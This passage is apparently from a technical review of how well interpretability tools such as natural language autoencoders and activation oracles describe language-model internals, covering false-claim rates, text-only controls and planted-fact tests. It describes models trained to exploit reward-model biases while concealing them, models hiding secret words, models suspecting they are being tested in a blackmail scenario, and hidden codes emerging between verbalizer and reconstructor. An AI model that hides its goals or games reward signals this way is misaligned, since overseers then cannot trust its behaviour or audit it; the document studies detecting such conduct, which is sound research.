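The auditor needs enough new claims to estimate how common each feature is among them, but doesn't need to know whether those claims are true. The method relies on the assumption described earlier, that claims with the same features are equally likely to be true in both groups. For claims about reasoning, the weight is undefined, because no claim checked against the text has that feature and the denominator is therefore zero. An auditor can get a finite answer by leaving that feature out and matching claims only on, say, length and specificity. But this means assuming that it makes no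 difference whether a claim is about text or reasoning, which is what the audit was supposed to test.

An auditor must check some claims about reasoning to get a denominator above zero. A conformal guarantee of 90% is possible with as few as nine checked explanations, but the cut-off would then have to be the strictest that any of the nine required, and very few claims might pass it. With 99, the auditor can ignore the nine most demanding cases. Either way, the checked explanations must come from the same kind of situation as the ones the auditor wants to judge.

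## How often explanation tools are wrong about the text

Researchers checked specific claims that several NLAs made about the text, and most were false. The reconstruction score, which NLA training optimizes, is a poor sign of whether a claim is true. Three other signs work somewhat better for claims about the text: how specific the claim is, whether it recurs at neighbouring positions, and whether deleting it makes the reconstruction worse.

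### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about passages like the Korean court history and record how specific each claim was.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share the text supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The passage concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | About 64% |
| Named entity | The passage mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | About 28% |
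| Detail | The passage contains a particular quotation | About 24% |

About a third of the thematic claims and about three quarters of the details were false. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage, which makes them harder to notice. For example, an invented royal chronicle fits naturally into an explanation about Korean history.

Random mistakes by the judge would make the gap between themes and details look smaller than it is. The researchers report that the judge, Haiku 4.5, is generally reliable but miscategorizes some claims. If it misjudged one claim in ten in each direction, the 64% would correspond to a true rate of about 68%, and the 24% to about 18%.

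The passages resembled ordinary pretraining text, which made up about 95% of the NLA's training data. Auditors mostly read conversations and long records of AI agents at work, so error rates on those texts could be different. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat as the NLAs trained and their reconstructions improved, so more training does not seem to reduce it.

### What a claim-accuracy score leaves out

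Bazzani and Mossing graded NLAs for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 documents. About two thirds were web pages and the rest were conversations with a chatbot. The NLA explained one activation from a random position in each document, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the claims into those about the text, those about how it would continue, and those that were uncheckable. Claude graded only the claims about the text, and any it could not grade as correct or incorrect were left out of the score.

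An explanation with one true claim about the text and nine invented motives would therefore score 100%. Leaving out the uncheckable claims is reasonable, since a judge could only grade them on how plausible they sound. But readers then need to know what share of the claims the score covers. Bazzani and Mossing also left out uncheckable claims when they rewarded an NLA for factual claims, so claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward.

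The score also depends on how the judge sorts the claims. "The verse is building up to a joke" is about the text, while "the model is preparing a joke" is about the model, and a verbalizer's terse notes could often mean either. If the judge classified doubtful claims about the text as uncheckable, the score would rise without the tool getting any better. A tool could also raise its score by making fewer and safer claims, because the score doesn't penalize omissions.

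The error rate is much higher when counted by explanation instead of by claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) discusses WorkspaceBench, a benchmark whose creators found that the surrounding text contradicted at least one claim in nearly every NLA explanation. This measure is very strict. If explanations each made ten independent claims, and each claim had a 90% chance of being true, 65% of explanations would still contain at least one error.

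WorkspaceBench also states that if a tool's verifiable claims are largely false, "we put low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims". This is a sensible default for a reader with no other evidence, but it assumes that the tool is no better at describing reasoning than at describing text.

Claim accuracy is harder to define for an activation oracle, because the user's question determines what the oracle makes claims about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated story about users choosing a brand name because it was memorable. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's, because an oracle can build its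 answer around the question.

### Reconstructing activations from false statements

The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that learned from deliberately false warm-start lists almost matched a normal NLA on reconstruction (0.68 against 0.70), but its claims were much less accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 graded both NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts, with instructions to be generous with partial credit. It rated only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims as true, compared with 7.6% of the normal NLA's. Training for reconstruction after the warm start had barely improved the first NLA's accuracy, from 0.08% to 0.7%, and had reduced the normal NLA's from 21% to 7.6%.

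The normal NLA's 7.6% is also far below the rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA, even though the latter had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61. The size of the gap means little because the judges and texts differed, but the reconstruction score is a poor basis for choosing between these two tools.

In a related experiment, the researchers ended every warm-start list with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer reliably copied the sentence at first, but training for reconstruction removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. Training removes a sentence that never changes because it uses up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. It can leave in false statements that vary with the text, because the reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which texts.

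The researchers also tested their idea that the last word of the text accounts for most of the score. When they kept only the final snippet of each warm-start list, which describes that word, the resulting NLA still scored 0.67. The other snippets can be wrong without lowering the score much, and a reader would look to them for the model's reasoning.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person reading the explanations will learn anything true. Take any NLA, and let $\sigma$ be a rule that swaps words in its explanations, such as "king" and "merchant". The verbalizer (AV) applies the rule after writing, and the reconstructor (AR) undoes it before reading:

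$$(\text{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\text{AV})=\text{AR}\circ\text{AV}.$$

The reconstructor still gets the original explanation, so its reconstructions don't change. But a person given the swapped version reads that a merchant ordered the purge at the Korean court. The proof shows that such an NLA could exist, not that training tends to produce one. Denamganaï acknowledges that, among the NLAs people actually train, good reconstruction might still go together with explanations that are true as a person reads them.

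Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion from their distinction between identifying a state and explaining it. They contrast reconstruction with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis of the model's internals suggested that it produced "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

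That intervention could have exposed a wrong explanation because it measured the model's own answer. An NLA's reconstructor doesn't provide a comparable check. It is trained on the verbalizer's explanations, and its output is compared with the activation, not with anything the model does. Šekrst and Geld concede that the Dallas experiment is also limited, since its features came from a more readable substitute for the original model.

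Their argument concerns only what reconstruction guarantees. Finding out how far it favours true claims in practice takes experiments on individual claims.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on the specific claims in an explanation. The test used a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed one claim to a false alternative, left the rest of the explanation alone, and ran the reconstructor again. The measure of success was

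$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-f}{1-f},$$

where $\cos(\hat h,h)$ is the similarity in direction between the reconstruction and the activation, and $f$ is the average similarity to an activation from some other text. Chance gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The unedited explanations scored 0.84.

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score $\tilde r$ by more than a chosen threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. It therefore depended on the explanation's general meaning and very little on any single fact.

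A grounded claim is not necessarily true, and an ungrounded claim is not necessarily false:

| | Changing the claim worsens the reconstruction | Changing it makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the text** | The reconstructor relies on a correct statement | The statement is correct, but the reconstructor ignores it or gets the same information elsewhere |
| **False of the text** | The reconstructor relies on a false statement | The statement is an invention that costs the verbalizer almost nothing |

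The figure of about 2% is a lower bound on the share of claims that are grounded in the activation, not the share that are true. In a control experiment, reconstruction picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed such claims at the same rate, the real share of grounded claims would be about 7% or 8%, which is still small.

Dingeto argues that this NLA gets details wrong because most of them are missing from the activation. A probe, a simple decoder trained directly on activations, recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic. If that is right, many of the false details are guesses about text that the activation no longer encodes.

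This weakens the inference that a tool that is wrong about the text is also wrong about the model's reasoning. A name from three paragraphs ago may no longer be in the activation, while a plan the model is about to carry out is more likely to be there, so a tool could be bad at names and reasonably good at plans. But the false names also show that when the activation doesn't contain the answer, the verbalizer rarely leaves a gap and usually writes something that fits the theme. It might well make up a motive in the same way if the activation contained none.

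The bottom left cell of the table is more worrying, because a false statement there helps the reconstruction. Dingeto looked for such statements in two small artificial settings, a story and a marketplace, built from templates with slots for facts whose correct values were known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false word conveyed information to the reconstructor. For example, a verbalizer might write "silver" whenever a story takes place at night, whether or not the story mentions silver. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points.

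One code filled a slot for a fact that came after the activation's position in the text. The model had not yet read that fact, so the verbalizer could not have been reporting it.

To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For coded slots, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at using the text.

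Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their NLAs. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. Those tests are good at detecting codes in spelling, word order or punctuation, but a code in the meaning of a false claim could survive them, because a claim about silver is still about silver when translated into French.

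### Picking the true account from a line-up

Denamganaï argues that an explanation containing false claims can still help a reader if its true claims distinguish the right account of the model from the wrong ones. Suppose an explanation correctly mentions trademark law but invents a client, a city and a quotation. Its claim accuracy is 25%, but a reader who only needs to know whether the conversation was about trademarks or copyright would still get the right answer. An explanation containing only true but general remarks would have perfect claim accuracy and might not settle the question.

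Denamganaï tested this with line-ups. A language model read a conversation and wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as its topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge, also a language model, saw only the NLA's explanation and had to choose the true account. The score is the average share of false versions that the true account beats, so guessing gives 0.5.

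A judge might spot the original without any evidence, for instance because all the rivals share an odd edit. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with an explanation from a different conversation and measured the gain over that floor:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, which is a gain of 12%.

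| What the judge read | Gain for Qwen2.5-7B | Gain for Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The NLA's explanation | 12% | 26% |
| The conversation itself | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The judge did much better when the wrong accounts came from other conversations, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's explanations against a floor close to 0.5. The explanations were good enough for the judge to identify the conversation, but mostly not good enough for it to distinguish a true description of that conversation from a slightly false one. This agrees with the Opus 4.6 study, in which themes were right much more often than details.

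Other tools did no better. An activation oracle for Gemma, asked only to "Describe this text.", gave the judge a gain of 19%. This prompt put the oracle at a disadvantage, because it is best at answering specific questions. The logit lens, an older method that lists the words an activation makes most likely, gave a gain of at most 7%.

So an explanation can be useful even if some of its claims are false, but in these tests the true claims were seldom the ones that mattered. The judge's gain was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when Denamganaï reworded the true account, so the explanations contained some usable detail. The experiment used fewer than 100 conversations per model, with one explanation from near the end of each. An auditor who read explanations from many positions might recover more. The line-ups also tested only facts that the conversation can confirm or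 refute, so they measure the same ability as claim accuracy, but in a more practical way.

Denamganaï also used line-ups to look for private codes in the two released NLAs. A reconstructor chose the accounts instead of a language model, and Denamganaï compared each NLA's own reconstructor with the other NLA's. On Qwen's explanations, the other NLA's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's, the gain was 12 points higher with Gemma's own reconstructor, but only when the true account kept its original wording. Gemma's explainer and reconstructor may therefore share some conventions that other models miss. Such conventions can't be the main reason for the poor line-up results, since both NLAs did badly.

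### Three signals of reliability, and what they could do for uncheckable claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for their themes and give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs across several positions. They based this approach on tests with claims about the text, and they also tried deletion as a check on single claims. Auditors would like to use all three signals on claims about the model's reasoning, which they can't check against the text.

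**Specificity.** Thematic claims are more reliable partly because a general claim is at least as likely to be true as a specific claim that implies it, whatever the subject. If "the model suspects that researchers wrote this email as a test" is true, then "the model is suspicious" must also be true. An auditor is therefore right to believe the general claim more readily.

The 64% accuracy for themes does not carry over in the same way to general claims about motives. A theme is spread over many words and leaves a strong trace in the activation, which the verbalizer can easily pick up. A general claim about motives lacks this advantage and may only restate the text's theme. If the text is an email about blackmail, "manipulation" is a correct theme whether or not the model feels manipulated.

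The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and checked whether its claims at the final token also appeared at earlier ones. True claims recurred more often than false ones. This makes sense if the real topic stays in the activations from one token to the next, while the verbalizer makes up a different name each time it lacks the real one.

Recurrence helps with claims about motives only if false claims recur less often than true ones. Suppose 30% of a tool's claims are true, and that true claims recur 60% of the time and false ones 20%. Then 56% of the recurring claims are true. But if the false claims are stock guesses, such as a suspicion that the verbalizer attaches to any text about blackmail, they may also recur 60% of the time. Only 30% of recurring claims would then be true, the same as for claims that don't recur. A passage about blackmail could prompt the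 same guess at each of ten tokens, because its topic stays the same.

Requiring claims to recur can also screen out true claims about brief states. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations revealed a model's secret word far more often at the start of its answer than anywhere else, while signs that a model had made up a fact were about equally common throughout the made-up passage. This requirement would keep the signs of made-up facts but discard many of the explanations that revealed the secret word.

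Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar problem in the blackmail test. In some transcripts the model wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations at neighbouring tokens did not mention any suspicion. When they measured how often models suspect a test, they counted a transcript if the explanation at any one of 50 sampled tokens mentioned it. This rule catches brief states, but it loses the protection against one-off inventions that comes from requiring a claim to recur.

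The deletion test removes a claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. It doesn't require access to the text, so an auditor could use it unchanged on claims about reasoning. It is also the only one of the three signals that compares a claim with the activation itself. In the Opus 4.6 study, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. However, the difference was noisy within single transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

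Removing a false claim hurt the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text. The effect of removing a claim therefore depends on its relevance as well as its truth. This weakens the signal for claims about motives, because an invented motive is usually relevant to the text. For example, the claim "The model feels manipulated" helps the reconstructor recover an activation from a text about manipulation, even if the model has no such reaction.

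Replacing a claim with a rival claim would be fairer than deleting it. An auditor could replace "the model suspects a test" with "the model takes the situation as real", which is just as relevant to the text, and see which version gives the better reconstruction. But the reconstructor learned what such phrases go with from the verbalizer's explanations. If the verbalizer writes about suspicion whenever a text looks artificial, the reconstructor will have learned to treat suspicion as a sign of artificial text, and the version that mentions suspicion will give the better reconstruction whether or not the model suspects a test.

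## Experiments that withhold the activation

An NLA that mentions suspicion whenever a text looks artificial may be reading the suspicion from the activation or guessing it from the text. Researchers can measure how well guessing works by giving a language model the text, or as much of it as they can recover, without the activation. If this text-only model does as well as the explanation tool, the tool might still be reading the original model's state, but its success is no evidence that it reads anything beyond the text.

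### Benchmarks that need only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to two older tools. The paper calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. One tool, Patchscopes, copies a single token's activation into a language model with no special training. The other, LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains a model to answer questions about the activations of every token in the text.

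Earlier researchers had evaluated such tools on six sets of factual questions. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the tool has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the text, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers for two 8-billion-parameter models.

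| What answered the question | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, from activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, from an activation | 38% | 27% |
| The ordinary model, from the text | 64% | 68% |

With Llama, LIT beat the text-only model on questions about athletes' sports and positions but did worse on questions about which countries foods come from. The overall scores provide no evidence that the activations gave the tools an advantage.

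This comparison is a little unfair to the tools, because the ordinary model saw the exact text. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to recover a text from its activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. Llama again averaged 64% when the text was recovered from every token's activations. The text recovered from a single activation was less accurate, but Llama's answers still matched Patchscopes on about half of the question sets.

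A tool could do the same thing internally by working out the nearby text from the activation and answering from that, which is called text inversion. Such a tool does use the activation, but an auditor learns nothing from it that they couldn't learn by reading the text.

### When the tool and the target model know different things

A tool can also answer from its own general knowledge, since it is a language model too. To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of imaginary people, which the tools had never seen. In one version, people's attributes fit their names. As a hypothetical example, someone called Giulia might come from Italy. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table gives Llama's average over six attributes, such as country and favourite food.

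| What the target model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tools did best when they could guess the answer from the name. After the shuffle, their answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, although the target model had learned only the shuffled ones. Most of Patchscopes' 12% came from sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to chance, since there are few likely answers and Patchscopes makes one attempt per layer.

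They then trained a tool on facts about a set of invented people. When the target model had also been trained on these facts, LIT was right 24% of the time on average. When the target model had not, LIT was right 27% of the time, though a tool that reported only information from the target should have scored close to zero. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were lucky guesses. A simple probe trained on the activations of the target model that had learned the facts scored only 25%, which suggests that those activations contained little for a tool to read.

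These experiments used small models and older tools, so the failures may not carry over to an NLA. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two contain mostly the same information. But this overlap also makes it hard to tell which model the information in an explanation came from.

### Activation oracles on safety-relevant tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models. In about 600,000 of the oracles' million training examples, the task was to predict words just before or after the activation, which is practice in text inversion. The testers designed three tasks on which they expected this skill not to help.

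| Task | Why the nearby text doesn't help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer to an arithmetic problem | The model hasn't written it yet | The oracle kept giving numbers like 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369 |
| Detect that a user's preference changed the model's answer | The model's written reasoning never mentions the user | The oracle did only slightly better than chance |
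| Identify what information a problem leaves out | The oracle gets activations only from neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a" | The oracle gave the same verdict for complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases, and never named the missing fact |

The oracle did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought, which the model often signals with the word "Wait". Across some 2,300 such moments, about 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text left about 5%. Text inversion could therefore explain roughly half of the successes, although the oracle may have reached some of those answers another way.

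Some of the remaining successes may also come from text. In 15 cases, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, but kept the words at the probed position the same. In one case, the model originally checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared immediately before the probed words. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before those words.

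Many answers were too vague to be wrong. A grader classed 49% of 77 descriptions of the model's reasoning as vague or generic. An oracle that only ever described the model as working through a calculation could still have high claim accuracy. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. For example, one mentioned the letters of the word BANANA while the model was working out how to arrange plates in a circle.

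The researchers also asked the oracle what information Qwen was leaving out when it gave censored answers about events such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well as the oracle, and sometimes gave more detail. The oracle even revealed some facts more readily without an activation. It was trained from a copy of Qwen, so it already had these facts, and the training seems to have weakened the censorship. Someone who saw only the answers it gave with activations would probably have concluded that the facts came from the activations.

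The researchers still think the problems look fixable, and they found some tasks on which the activations did help. When they nudged a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. A language model reading the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. The oracle also chose the right reason for a change of course on about 10 of 15 multiple-choice questions. A model given only the words at that position got about 7 right, but the difference is too small to mean much.

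### Training oracles to look beyond the text

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made four changes in response to these problems:

- **Questions about what comes next.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.
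- **The model's own writing.** The oracle practises predicting words on text that the target model wrote, instead of web pages.
- **More layers.** The oracle receives activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- **A stronger signal.** The activations enter the oracle at twice the previous strength.

On a new set of tests, where 0 is chance, the overall score rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The new questions contributed the most, raising the score to 0.31 on their own. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but say the oracle is much more pleasant to use, because it is more specific and follows instructions better.

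They also argue that the earlier tests underrated the original oracle. It tended to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, so it was right only 50% of the time on a test of whether a user had swayed the model. Yet for a random pair of one swayed and one unswayed answer, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the swayed answer 83% of the time. The default "No" can't fully explain the earlier results, though, because the earlier researchers also measured this ranking and got 60%, with only 20 examples and a larger model.

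The number of activations also matters. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation. It scored 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was higher than the score of an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text.

But the oracle had been trained to answer such questions and the ordinary Qwen had not, so the training may have mattered more than the activations. A fairer control would be a second model trained on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues trained such a model early in their project and found that it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this result only in a footnote and don't consider it strong evidence, but this is the comparison an auditor would most want to see done properly.

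Even that control would not fully withhold the activation because, as they point out, a copy of the target model computes the same activations when it reads the text. If an oracle only ties with the copy, an auditor could question the copy instead, but the oracle may still be reading the target's activations. A tie with an unrelated model counts more against the oracle, because that model has no access to the target's activations.

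Researchers disagree about how much advantage a copy of a model has over other models in explaining the original. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internals did so better than other models, even more capable ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when Qwen and Llama models were trained on the same data to predict how one of them would respond to changed prompts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage at explaining its own activations comes from already working in that internal format, and is not evidence of introspection. It makes sense to test explanation tools against both a trained copy and an unrelated model.

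### Why checkable claims can't separate reading from guessing

For claims about the text, the text-only control has an advantage that no tool can overcome. Let $Y$ be a fact that the transcript $T$ settles, $h$ an activation and $z$ the explanation. Denamganaï shows that

$$I(Y;z)\le I(Y;h)\le I(Y;T),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The target model computes the activation from the transcript, and the tool writes the explanation from the activation, so neither step can add information about $Y$.

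Anyone who reads the text competently will therefore do at least as well on checkable claims as the best possible explanation tool. A good score on these claims doesn't distinguish a tool that reads the activation from one that guesses the text equally well.

The inequality is about the information available, and a weak reader may not extract all of it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. So the explanations revealed information that Qwen had represented but did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the explanations would have been much less useful to an auditor with a strong model.

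Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all their main evaluations of NLAs. They use those evaluations to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that an NLA is needed. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that NLAs and several other tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone in judging whether editing a prompt would change the model's behaviour, even though the text doesn't settle that question.

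Another kind of test keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same text to three versions of a model that play Taboo, each with a different secret word, and applies an NLA trained on the original model. The explanations pointed to three different answers. Text inversion can't produce that result, and neither can the general knowledge of the NLA, which wasn't trained on the secrets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes a similar condition for oracles, in which every version of the model processes the same fixed reply.

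Matching only the words at the probed position isn't enough, because a tool could recover differences in the earlier text from the activation, which would still be text inversion. One of Bauer and colleagues' tests has this weakness, as did the earlier task with incomplete problems, though the oracles failed that task anyway.

### Do unprompted explanations leave less room for guessing?

Most of these failures involved tools that answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an NLA's explanations stronger evidence because no question prompts them. They also speculate that a verbalizer is less able to draw its own conclusions because it receives a single activation instead of the whole text. A verbalizer also can't rely entirely on copying out the text, because its explanations are shorter than the texts it was trained on, though they sometimes quote sentences word for word.

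But guessing a motive doesn't require the whole text, and the theme may be enough. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten sample explanations and asked it to write similar ones for competition mathematics problems, using only the wording of each problem. They then gave its explanations to the reconstructors of three publicly available NLAs. The best of ten explanations led to reconstructions as good as those from the real verbalizer, which had seen the activation, but a single explanation usually did not.

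Picking the best of ten requires the true activation, so a little information about it leaked into the comparison. The NLAs also reconstructed these activations badly, and for one of the three, the average activation was a better estimate than the NLA's reconstruction. The experiment shows that reconstruction scores at this level can't rule out that verbalizers guess, but it doesn't show that they do.

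An unprompted claim is weaker evidence the more likely the tool was to make it anyway. The invented figures below show how often a tool makes a claim when the model is in the state described and how often it makes the same claim when the model is not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which the claim should multiply an auditor's odds that the model is in that state.

| Claim | If true of the model | If false | Factor |
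|---|---|---|---|
| An oracle, when asked, answers that the model takes the user for a Russian speaker | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| An NLA mentions Russian unprompted, though nothing in the text suggests it | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| An NLA mentions suspicion of a test unprompted, in a contrived story about blackmail | 20% | 10% | 2 |

The argument for unprompted explanations is strong in the Russian case but much weaker for the blackmail story, because the text itself supplies the cue that an oracle would get from a question. The verbalizer was also warm-started on guesses about a model's thinking, which has an effect like asking it the same question about every input.

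Reading many explanations weakens the evidence further. Suppose an auditor samples 50 tokens and counts any mention of Russian as evidence. If a false mention turns up in 1% of explanations, independently each time, the chance of at least one is 39%. A true mention is almost certain to appear in a sample that large, so the factor drops from 20 to about 2.5. An auditor who started with no question in mind and noticed whichever claim seemed most alarming would be even more likely to pick out a false one.

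*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a compromise that removes the cue but still allows questions. One model turns the activation into text without seeing the question, and another answers the question from that text alone. But the first model learns to reconstruct the input, so the method is text inversion by design. It may reduce invented details about the input, but it gives the second model little information about the target's reasoning.

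Auditors can estimate an NLA's false-mention rate by having a model that has never seen the activation write explanations of the same text. If 30 out of 100 of these explanations say that the target model suspects a test, the same claim from the NLA is weak evidence. If none do, the claim is at least not an obvious guess from the text. The model writing these explanations should imitate the NLA's style and know about as much as the NLA does about how models behave in tests, because a poor guesser would make the NLA look more reliable than it is.

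## Experiments in which the internal fact is known

Comparing an NLA with an imitator that never saw the activation shows how easy a claim is to guess, but not whether it is true. To check whether it is true, researchers need cases where they know something about the model's internals without relying on the tool. They can plant a fact in the model, shift its internal state in a known direction, or change the prompt and see how its behaviour changes.

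### Secret words and a hidden goal

The simplest fact to plant in a model is a secret word. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs on 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that play Taboo, each with a different secret word, using 100 prompts per version. They took one explanation at the token that opens the model's turn, before the model had written any hint, and had Claude Opus 4.8 guess three words from it. The secret word is not in the text at that point, so text inversion can't recover it, and a blind guess would almost never be right.

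Activation oracles also do well on planted facts. Anthropic reports that its oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, even though they were trained only on activations from the original model, not the altered versions. The exception was a task in which ordinary prompting could get the model to reveal the hidden fact. In another task, the oracle had to identify the subject of the narrow dataset that researchers had used to make a model broadly misaligned.

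A tool can miss a planted fact because it reads the wrong layer. For six of the secret words, including "snow" and "ship", Bazzani and Mossing's basic NLA revealed the word more often from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on. They found the same when they added a direction for one of 58 concepts to Qwen's activations while it read ordinary web pages. When they added the direction at layer 12, the explanations mentioned the concept more reliably at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24. The text stayed the same, so the NLA must have read the concept from the activation. However, the added direction was as large as a typical activation, and concepts that arise in the model without intervention may be represented much more weakly.

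Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more realistic planted fact, a hidden goal. They started with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

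Auditing agents run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing chocolate in the recipes was not enough. Some agents had an NLA, and others had a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks an activation into a small number of labelled features.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
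|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Agents succeeded more often | No reliable improvement |
| Only the documents from the first stage | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found explanations that described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The NLA mainly helped agents connect a quirk to its cause, and didn't help them find many more quirks.

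The layer mattered here too. NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. The researchers also found that an earlier grading rubric gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause for such evidence and tuned the rubric on 22 reports they had graded by hand.

It is less clear whether the NLA read the hidden goal from the activations. Its training text did not include the fictional study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the study. The verbalizer might have detected only "chocolate" in the activation and supplied the rest from what it had already learned. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters if the explanation is supposed to describe what the model was representing at that token. Running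 the same NLA on the original Haiku's activations for the same recipe would help to settle the question, because the original model was never trained on the study.

### An oracle that misses one word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports a failure that a good general record would hide. The researchers trained oracles on activations from models that were already hiding a word, then tested whether those oracles could name the secret words of various models. These are the results for models that gave helpful hints:

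| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle failed on the word its training model had hidden, even when applied to a different model. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle whose training model had hidden "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". An oracle whose training model had hidden "moon" did the reverse. The oracles were often confident in their wrong answers, so a confidence threshold would not reliably have caught the errors.

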